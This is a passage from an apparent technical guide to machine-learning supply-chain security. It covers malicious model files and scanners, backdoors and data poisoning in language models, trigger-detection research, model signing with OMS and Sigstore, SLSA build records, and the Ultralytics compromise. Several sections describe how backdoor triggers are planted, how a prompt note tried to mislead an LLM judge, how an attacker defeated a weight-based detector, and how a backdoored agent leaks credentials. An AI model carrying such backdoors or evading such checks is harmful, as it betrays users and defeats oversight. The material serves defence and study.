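The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not process, which makes the older scanners look better than they are. For example, the test set contains seven of the specially packed files from Liu and colleagues' study. Picklescan could not process any of them, yet its miss rate is 0%. Counting those seven as missed would raise the rate to 7.6%.

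DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model makes the judgement. The results in the table are for a version of DeepSeek-V4. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 hostile files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The 24 files only demonstrated an attack, for example by printing a message, and would not have harmed the system.

An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues added a note telling the model to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still recognised the attack. That test is too limited to show how well DITTO would resist more skilful attempts.

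### Watching a model while it loads

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loaded models in an isolated environment and recorded the process's requests to the operating system. Loading a model mainly involves reading files and reserving memory, so the list of expected actions can be short. The researchers used the behaviour of about 1,600 models to draw up lists for PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, and each list has 4 to 21 entries. Their program, RE-MOAT, raises an alarm at any other action, such as opening a network connection or trying to read an SSH key. This works however the file hides its code, as long as the code acts during the test.

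RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks it was tested on, including four that used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. It raised no false alarms on 334 models from an earlier study. Its miss rate depends on which models count as malicious. By the earlier study's labels, adjusted for a few unsuitable files, it missed 21 of 80 malicious models (26%). Digregorio and colleagues reclassified those 21 as harmless because most only printed a message and the rest could not do any damage as they stood. By that definition, RE-MOAT detected all 59 remaining malicious models.

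The stricter labels are more useful to someone choosing a model. A model doesn't need to print a message while it loads, and a publisher who hid a print command in one version could hide something worse in the next.

The researchers then tested 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran commands, and others opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine. But nobody inspected the unflagged files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The test also left out 10,815 files that needed additional libraries, and it covered only loading the files, not using them afterwards. RE-MOAT has no protection against code that stays inactive when it detects that it is being monitored.

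### Why most alarms can be false

The 23 confirmed attacks among 77,974 files amount to about one hostile file in 3,400. Suppose a scanner checked the same files with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% and missed no attacks:

- Correct alarms: 23
- False alarms: 77,951 × 0.007 ≈ 546
- Share of alarms that are correct: 23 / (23 + 546) ≈ 4%

About 24 of every 25 alarms would be false, even though the scanner correctly classifies 99.3% of harmless files. With Picklescan's false-positive rate of 28.7%, there would be about 22,400 false alarms, and only one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

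The calculation uses the false-alarm rate from one collection of files and the number of attacks from another, so the actual figures could differ. But false alarms will outnumber correct alerts whenever the false-alarm rate is well above the share of malicious files.

An alarm is more likely to be correct if the file is suspicious for other reasons. Suppose one in 100 files from newly created accounts is hostile. Among 10,000 such files, the same scanner would raise 100 correct alarms and 69 false ones, so 59% of its alarms would be correct.

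False alarms are a bigger burden for a hub than for a company that uses a few models. A company that scans 20 harmless pickle files a year at a false-alarm rate of 0.7% has a 13% chance of getting at least one false alarm, so it can investigate each one. At 28.7%, it would get about six a year and might start ignoring them.

### How a backdoor works

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the expected answer is the one the user suggests. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model answers Quito.

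A backdoor in a model's weights is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. A file scanner doesn't find it because there is no hidden instruction to detect, and converting the file to safetensors doesn't remove it.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal such behaviour either. Guessing the trigger is impractical because there are too many possibilities. In Khilar's model, "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens, or pieces of text, from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 billion billion, four-token sequences.

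### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and publish the model. An honest publisher may also release a backdoored model unknowingly, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a trigger. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

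The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but didn't need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the text. One such study used 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest models.

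The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned models. In those tests, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

The experiments show that a huge training set doesn't protect a model by itself, so a user would need training records to rule out many kinds of poisoning. But 250 documents may not be enough for every model or purpose. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is simpler than writing code with a subtle flaw. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

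### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. Given only the markers that open a conversation, a backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned training examples it has memorised, including the trigger. The scanner collects suspicious strings from this output and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable, as real triggers tend to do. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

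According to Khilar, this method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Microsoft tested the scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works best if the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that were trained to write insecure code and whose output varies. Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone.

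For a broader test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, created about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They used five kinds of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Single word | "pls" before or after the request |
| Phrase | A statement that the year is 2027 |
| Meaning | Any of several ways to refer to Joe Biden |
| Style | A request written in Gen-Z slang |
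| Topic | Any discussion of Elon Musk |

The researchers assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous questions, but not the trigger. Their simplest method inserts about 24,000 candidate strings into test prompts, one at a time, and ranks them by how often they cause the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, so the test measures only whether a trigger stands out once it is tried. A defender could try every single token in the model's vocabulary but not every phrase, and a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording to try.

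Three automated methods for finding triggers never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings also exist for models without a backdoor. In some of the backdoored models, so many random strings worked that the trigger didn't stand out, and in one case it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves so easily suspicious in itself, and a defender could reject it without knowing the trigger.

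In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) search for hidden behaviour without guessing what triggers it. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those where the two differ most.

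In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts merely related to Harry Potter also produced large differences, which would give a defender a clue. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked the relevant prompts, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.78 on the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

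The method can reveal a trigger only if the defender's prompts include something related to it, and the researchers had deliberately added some related prompts. It also covers hidden behaviour that didn't come from poisoned data, such as a model underperforming on purpose in evaluations. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on one of their backdoored models, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

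Khilar's method, from November 2026, compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the weight changes affect that token, compared with the changes in the clean versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

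But Khilar also built attacks against the method. When the attacker's training penalised the pattern the method looks for, the method failed on all eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. The method also needs a trusted base model, and the results cover only small models.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose triggers don't appear in a single prompt. Some respond to several strings spread over a conversation, and others become active when a user fine-tunes the model. Khilar summarises proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can find. In those proofs, the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't show that backdoors from poisoned data are equally hard to find.

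All four teams tested their methods on language models, so the company can't assume that any of them would work on its image classifier.

### What a user can do in practice

To check a pickle file for hidden code, the company can start with the results of the scanners Hugging Face already runs, which include ClamAV, VirusTotal and tools from Protect AI and JFrog, according to Digregorio and colleagues. It can then add a different kind of check, such as loading the file on an isolated machine and recording the system calls with the Linux tool `strace`. Adding more scanners that work the same way helps less, because 19 of Liu and colleagues' 22 packing variants got past all four. If a scanner crashes, skips a file or reports an error, the company should treat the file as unchecked.

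To check the model's behaviour, the team can have staff label a few hundred photographs of its own returned goods, then compare the model's answers with those labels. The set should include unusual pictures, such as items with stickers, handwriting or bad lighting. This test shows whether the model is good enough for the job and may expose crude tampering. But a backdoored model will pass if its trigger is a particular sticker that appears in none of the test photographs.

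If the model is a language model, the team can also compare its scores on standard tests with those of a trusted version. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, backdoors hardly changed most scores but changed those on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10%.

Since these tests can miss a backdoor, the company should also limit the damage from a wrong classification. A fraudster who knows the trigger could put the sticker on broken goods so that the model classifies them as undamaged and the company pays a refund. The company can require a person to approve large refunds and have staff inspect a random 5% of parcels, regardless of how the model classifies them. If the fraudster sends 30 such parcels, the chance that staff inspect at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

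An agent that can use tools needs stricter limits. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that does its normal work but also sends credentials to an attacker if the system date is in 2026. A test with an earlier date would miss the backdoor, and so would a filter for strange phrases in prompts, since the date is an ordinary part of the agent's input. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that attackers' triggers have generally shifted from odd-looking words to natural language.

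The program that carries out the agent's tool calls can check each one against a fixed list of permitted tools and destinations before running it. This check works even when a malicious call looks harmless, whereas filters that look for suspicious calls can miss it. *SilentCall* cites an attack in which a backdoored agent disguised data theft as ordinary retrieval requests, and the filters NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard failed to stop it. Denying the agent access to credentials also prevents it from leaking them.

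## Signing models and verifying the signature

None of the checks so far shows who published a model. The invented company pinned `parcel-lab/damage-classifier` to a commit, but an intruder could have replaced the weights before the company pinned it. A digital signature can expose such a replacement if the publisher signed the model before uploading it.

### What a digital signature proves

A signer first creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A signing program combines the private key with the hash of a file to produce a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches both the key and the file. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key, and a signature for one file doesn't match any other.

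A valid signature therefore proves that the file is unchanged and that someone with the private key signed it, but not who that person is. An attacker can create a key pair in a second and produce a valid signature for a malicious model, so the verifier also needs a reliable way to connect the key to the publisher.

### One signature for many files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it covers a whole model:

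1. The signing program computes the hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information for checking them in one small file, which the publisher uploads beside the model.

Suppose the company's model consists of three files. Its manifest, in simplified form and with shortened hashes, would be:

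```text
config.json                 a41c...
model.safetensors           b71e...
preprocessor_config.json    09d2...
```

A verifier checks the signature on this list, hashes the three downloaded files and compares the results with the list. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so programs that don't support signatures can still load them.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file has its own signature, someone could combine files from different releases. Every signature would be valid, even though the publisher never released that combination. Signing only the weights is even riskier. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's templates and metadata, which signatures often don't cover. Signing the complete release prevents that attack if the user verifies the signature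 when running the model.

### How long hashing takes

Almost all the work of signing a large model is hashing. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured it on a powerful server with 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.9 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 157 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds (32 minutes) |

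Mixtral-8x22B is 5.5 times as large as gemma-7b but took about 90 times as long, because it doesn't fit into the server's memory and the program had to wait for the disk. To save time, the program splits large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashes several at once. Creating the signature added about half a second, and checking one took about six milliseconds on top of the hashing.

A program can avoid most of the delay from hashing a model by doing it during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested this with 140 gigabytes of files, which took 37 minutes to download. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again.

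### Signing with a short-lived key

A publisher who signs with the same private key for years has to back it up, replace it from time to time and tell users if it leaks. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids this by tying each signature to an online identity. Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, a registry for Java, already use it for software, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Signing a model works as follows:

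1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a token that states the signer's identity.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the new public key belongs to that identity. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes.
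4. The program signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that only allows new entries. Rekor returns proof that it has recorded them, and the program stores this proof in the signature file.

This method is called keyless signing, although it uses a key for a few minutes. Users can still verify the signature years later because the signature file includes evidence that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid.

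A GitHub workflow can also sign a model. The signing identity then consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag, much as in trusted publishing. Malicious code in that workflow could sign a malicious model under the same identity.

Rekor records fraudulent signatures as well as genuine ones, so publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. The log doesn't ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google (2025) says it does. An attacker with the publisher's identity could sign a second version for one victim, and that victim's check would succeed. The log would contain both signatures, but someone would still have to notice the extra one.

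### Keys and certificates for private use

Some companies can't use a public service, or don't want their signatures in a public log. OMS also works with other methods:

| Method | What the verifier must have | Does signing need the public internet? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Sigstore service | The signer's identity and identity provider | Yes | The identity appears in a public log |
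| Private Sigstore service | The same, plus the company's Sigstore settings | No | The company has to run the service |
| Long-lived key | The signer's public key | No | A thief can sign until every verifier stops trusting the key |
| Company certificate | The company's root certificate | No | The company has to protect its keys and manage certificates |

Signers can keep a long-lived key on a hardware device that never releases it, which makes it harder to copy.

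Meiklejohn and colleagues say verification of a Sigstore signature happens entirely offline, while Kliukovkin says it requires access to the public service. The disagreement probably concerns Sigstore's own public keys. The signature file contains the certificate and the proof from the log, but the verifier also needs current copies of those keys, which an isolated machine can't download itself.

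### Signing and verifying the three-file model

Suppose `parcel-lab` signs as `release@parcel-lab.example`, using a Google account. The standard tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), gives this syntax:

```bash
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
model_signing sign damage-classifier --signature model.sig
```

The second command opens a login page and then writes `model.sig`. The company downloads that file with the complete model folder and runs:

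```bash
model_signing verify damage-classifier \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@parcel-lab.example \
  --identity_provider https://accounts.google.com
```

The result depends on what has happened to the folder:

| Change since `parcel-lab` signed | Verification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | All three hashes match |
| One byte of `model.safetensors` is different | Fails | The file's hash doesn't match the manifest |
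| Someone added `helper.py` | Fails | The manifest doesn't list this file |
| Someone deleted `config.json` | Fails | The manifest lists a file that is missing |
| An attacker replaced the weights and signed the folder with another account | Fails | The signature is valid, but the identity is not the expected one |
| An attacker restored an older release and its signature | Succeeds | `parcel-lab` did sign those files |

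Red Hat tried the deletion with one of IBM's Granite language models, and the tool reported "Signature mismatch". A model downloaded with `from_pretrained` may also fail verification, because the function fetches only the files it needs.

Sigstore's *Releases* describes the option `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which makes the tool accept files that are not in the manifest. With this option, the check would succeed despite `helper.py`, so a team shouldn't use it just to clear an error.

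The tool checks the signature against the identity in the command, so the attacker's signature passes if the team copies that identity from the attacker's model page. The team has to get the right identity from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the publisher's website, and store it with the model's entry in the inventory. For Granite, IBM tells users to expect `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and names its own login service as the identity provider. Users need both because they can trust the address only if they trust the service that verified it.

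The older release in the last row may contain a flaw that `parcel-lab` has since fixed. As Kliukovkin notes, an attacker could also substitute a different model that the same publisher signed. The company's commit pin prevents both substitutions if the team pinned the right version. A team without a pin should check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

For a long-lived key, the commands are:

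```bash
model_signing sign key damage-classifier --private_key key.priv
model_signing verify key damage-classifier \
  --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

To verify a signature made with a company certificate, the current documentation uses `model_signing verify certificate` with the option `--certificate_chain`. Some announcements from 2025 leave out the word `certificate`. Without it, the current tool defaults to checking for a Sigstore signature, so commands copied from those announcements won't work.

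### The argument for signing open models

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that publishers of open models should start signing them now. Users currently have to trust the model card. Attackers who get into someone else's account can also publish under that person's name, and in 2023 a researcher found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens.

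They think technical measures can hardly prevent such attacks, because many rely on malware, leaked credentials or deception, which security experts have fought for decades. They aim to detect attacks instead, as Certificate Transparency does. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates. Engineers then created public logs of such certificates, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Publishers could likewise search Rekor for false signatures on their models.

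Meiklejohn and colleagues also list the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that signing adds too much overhead. They largely answer the objection about overhead with their measurements. To deal with the changing tools, they propose that hubs add signing to the upload process, so that developers of machine-learning frameworks don't have to change anything.

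The attackers behind the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter used their own account and could have given their files a valid signature, so signing would have helped only users who checked that the signer was OpenAI. Signing helps more when an intruder changes a genuine repository. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, users had to rely on the company's finding that nobody had tampered with public models. If publishers had signed those models before uploading them, users could have checked for themselves.

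That benefit depends on who signs. If the hub signs each upload automatically, publishers have no extra work, but an intruder who controls the hub or steals an upload token may get a valid signature. If the publisher signs right after training, with an identity separate from the hub account, an attacker has to compromise both.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's three levels

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, proposes to introduce signing in stages. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) defines three levels:

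| Level | What the publisher signs | What the invented company could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artefact integrity | The model's files | `parcel-lab` released exactly these files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the links to earlier models and other dependencies | Which version of the general image model `parcel-lab` fine-tuned |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Also statements about training, test results and compliance | Whether the signed statements meet the company's rules |

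At every level, users first decide whose signatures they trust, then check the files. They can add their own rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

OMS currently provides the first level. The higher levels need signed statements about how a model was made, and even a correctly signed statement can be false. CoSAI answers that users can trace a false statement to its signer and stop trusting that signer. This works better for a company with a reputation to lose than for a new account that an attacker can abandon.

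### Objections to model signing

Signing a model achieves little if nobody verifies the signature. PyPI once let authors upload signatures made with PGP, an older system based on long-lived keys. Few authors did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures, so PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. Sigstore removes only some of the work. Participants interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reported problems with its log and said that little of the verification was automated.

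Automatic checks would help more than asking every developer to run a command. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on groups of servers. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, but it was still an early version and checks only programs that an administrator has labelled. Kliukovkin has proposed a similar check for KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes. His design blocks a model if its signature is missing or invalid, because otherwise an attacker who can change the model could avoid the check by deleting the signature file.

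A stolen account is a more basic problem, because the thief can sign as the publisher and pass every check. With public Sigstore, those signatures at least appear in the log. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and is developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. But the publisher may see the entry only after users have loaded the hostile model. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign without leaving any public trace.

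Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI recommends that anyone who modifies a model should verify the original and then sign the result. A user of a quantized copy then knows who made it, but can't tell from the signature whether it is faithful to the original. To find out, the user would have to repeat the conversion and compare the files.

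In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. None did, partly because the format has no field for the settings of the computer that made the file. In a trial with four repositories, they supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight quantized files byte for byte. Better records could therefore make many copies checkable.

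The public log also raises a privacy concern because it permanently shows who signed what and when. Some corporate users in the interview study avoided it for that reason. A company can sign with a shared email address, as IBM does, or with a workflow's identity. It can also run a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't search the log for suspicious signatures.

*Speranza* (2023) proposes a way to hide individual signers' identities in a public system. Users can verify that the rightful maintainer signed a package without learning who that is, but the certificate authority and the package registry still know. Users have to trust both more, because the design gives up the ability to detect a compromise of either.

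### Who signs and who verifies in 2026

| Hub | Who signs models? | Does loading a model check the signature by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Some publishers, including IBM | No |
| Kaggle | The hub, on the uploader's behalf, in a 2025 experiment | No; the experimental hub checked it and displayed the result |
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | NVIDIA, for the models it publishes | No |

In 2025, the developer ralphbean described the plans for OMS in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploads at the time, and the OMS developers hoped to persuade the company to add one. IBM signs its Granite models on Hugging Face but calls the signing experimental.

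OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's Kaggle has integrated OMS, but also describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. The prototype shows that a hub can sign models without changing how people upload them, but the case study doesn't show that most models on Kaggle are signed.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. It says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, using a company certificate. In its security documentation that summer, NVIDIA said only that it had "started signing models" and aimed to sign all of them eventually. Users can look for the "Signed" badge on the page of the model version they want.

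Even NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, doesn't verify these signatures automatically. It compares the files with known checksums, which detects damaged downloads. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the signature separately by downloading the model, signature and certificate and running the command by hand. In July 2026, Kliukovkin still described verification in model-serving systems as manual.

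Hugging Face supports signed Git commits, which are easy to confuse with signed models. A signed commit shows that the holder of a particular key approved a change to the repository. The signature is part of the Git history, so it is lost when someone copies only the model's files to another server. An OMS signature is a separate file that a team can copy with the model and verify without Git.

Signed commits are also rare on the hub. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found them in fewer than 2% of models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion Git commits from all kinds of software. The first figure counts models and the second counts commits, but both show that most people don't sign when it is optional.

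### Signing the company's own copy

The invented company can benefit from signatures even if `parcel-lab` never signs anything. It already keeps an inspected copy of the model in a private mirror. Whoever approves that copy can sign it with a company key, and the production service can refuse to load any model without a valid signature from that key. The private key must be stored outside the mirror, so that an intruder who gets into the mirror can replace the files but can't sign the replacements.

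Ralphbean describes a similar arrangement for larger companies, in which a security team and a quality team each sign the model after their own checks. The production system loads it only if both signatures are present.

The service should ideally verify the files just before loading them. If it verifies them once after the download and then leaves them in a shared folder, another program could change them before the model starts.

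## Tracing how an artefact was built

A signature can prove who published a release, but not which source code went into it. In the Trivy attack, the project's own pipeline built a release from malicious files that were not in the repository. A build record, or provenance, helps investigators and users trace a release back to the process that produced it.

### What a build record contains

For a software release, the record usually covers four things:

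- The source commit lets a reviewer find the exact code.
- The workflow contains the instructions for the build.
- The builder is the service that carried them out, such as GitHub Actions.
- The other inputs include settings, packages and base images.

A publisher could write a build record by hand, so the record is only as credible as whoever produced and signed it. Users also need to know what the record should contain. For example, a team that expects a program to be built by the `release.yml` workflow in a certain repository can reject a copy built anywhere else.

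### SLSA's build levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", is a specification for build records and the services that produce them. The current version, according to SLSA's *Tracks*, is 1.2. Its build levels, as SLSA's *Build* defines them, differ mainly in how hard it is to forge the record or tamper with the build:

| Level | Requirement | Threat it addresses | What can still go wrong |
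|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | Anything |
| L1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | Anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Hostile code can interfere during the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build | The source code or a dependency may itself be hostile |

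A level applies to one artefact's build and not to its dependencies, so a program built at L3 can include a package that has no build record.

Version 1.2 also has a Source Track, which covers how a commit got into the repository. Its records can show whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the review requirements and which accounts took part.

### Making and checking a record on GitHub

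GitHub calls its signed build records artifact attestations. Suppose the invented company also releases its program as a compressed file. After the build, its workflow would run this step:

```yaml
- uses: actions/attest-build-provenance@v3
  with:
    subject-path: dist/sorter-2.4.0.tar.gz
```

The job needs the permissions `id-token: write` and `attestations: write`. The action then works as follows:

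1. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash.
2. It requests a signed token from GitHub that identifies the repository, workflow and commit, as in trusted publishing.
3. It copies these details into the record.
4. It exchanges the token for a short-lived Sigstore certificate and signs the record.
5. It uploads the record to GitHub, where users can find it by the file's hash.

With hashes and addresses shortened and some fields left out, the record might look like this:

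```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "sorter-2.4.0.tar.gz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "5ce8..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": ".../returns-co/sorter",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
          "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4.0"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
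        "digest": { "gitCommit": "e19b..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": ".../release.yml@refs/tags/v2.4.0" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": ".../runs/81234/attempts/1" }
    }
  }
}
```

- `subject` identifies the file by its name and hash.
- `predicateType` identifies the format, here SLSA's format for build records.
- `externalParameters` gives the repository, the workflow file and the tag or branch for which it ran.
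- `resolvedDependencies` lists inputs. GitHub enters only the source commit. That commit includes the project's lockfiles, so a reviewer can work out which packages and actions the build should have used, but not what it restored from a cache.
- `builder` identifies the workflow that produced the record. If the project calls a reusable workflow to build and sign, that workflow appears here instead.
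- `invocationId` points to the run, where a reviewer can see which steps succeeded.

A user checks the downloaded file with GitHub's command-line tool:

```bash
gh attestation verify sorter-2.4.0.tar.gz \
  --repo returns-co/sorter \
  --signer-workflow returns-co/sorter/.github/workflows/release.yml
```

The tool hashes the file, fetches the matching record, and checks the signature and the identity of the workflow. The check fails if someone altered the file after the build or built it in another repository, but it doesn't detect changes that hostile code made to the file before the action computed the hash.

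npm publishes similar records for packages that come from a workflow. PyPI's publish attestations are simpler and mainly tie a file to the workflow that uploaded it. Many Python packages have none, because PyPI accepts attestations only through trusted publishing. In May 2026, Nesbitt (2026) found that about 22% of some 56,000 repositories that use the standard PyPI publishing action had switched to trusted publishing. A user who rejected every package without an attestation would therefore have to do without much of PyPI.

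### The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a Python library for finding and outlining objects in images. The library had about 61 million downloads when the attack happened, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

The project's workflows put the name of a pull request's branch into a shell command. The maintainers fixed this weakness in August 2024 after someone reported it. Nesbitt recounts that they reintroduced it by mistake ten days after publishing the advisory.

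On 4 December, an account called `openimbot` opened two draft pull requests from branches whose names were shell commands. When the workflow inserted the first branch name, the runner downloaded and executed the attacker's script. The attacker then deleted the script and its commit, but the security company GitGuardian had kept a copy. The script searched the runner's memory for an access token and the address of the cache server, then sent both to a temporary web address. It copied the method Adnan Khan had published earlier that year. GitGuardian thinks the attacker never used the second pull request, because the first had worked.

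GitGuardian also notes that the attacker had write access to the repository but didn't change the source code, where anyone reading the repository could have seen the change. The attacker poisoned the build cache instead. The project's release workflow restored the altered files, built them into version 8.3.41 and uploaded that version to PyPI. The workflow released version 8.3.42 the same way.

Both versions started a cryptocurrency miner when a user created one of the library's YOLO models on a Linux computer or a recent Mac. On 5 December, users of Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, noticed that Google had banned them for suspected abuse. The maintainers then published clean versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44.

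According to Socket, two more malicious versions appeared on PyPI about 36 hours after the first attack. Version 8.3.45 sent the user's environment variables, which often include credentials, to the attacker. Schulz and colleagues found that the first 100 messages from Linux arrived within 43 seconds and came from about 50 installations. Of these, 44 were in GitHub Actions jobs, so the attack was already spreading through the library to other projects' pipelines. Version 8.3.46 installed a miner again, this time only on Linux.

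| Malicious versions | How they reached PyPI | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's own release workflow, with a poisoned cache | Valid |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | An API token that the maintainers had not revoked | None |

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the attestations helped investigators. The attestations for the first two versions pointed to the project's release workflow, so the hostile code had to come from the repository or enter during the build. The repository was clean, so investigators turned to the build and found the poisoned cache. The later two versions had no attestations, and there was no activity in the repository when they appeared, so the attacker must have uploaded them directly. PyPI traced these uploads to a token that the workflow could still read, which may have been left over from before the project switched to trusted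 publishing.

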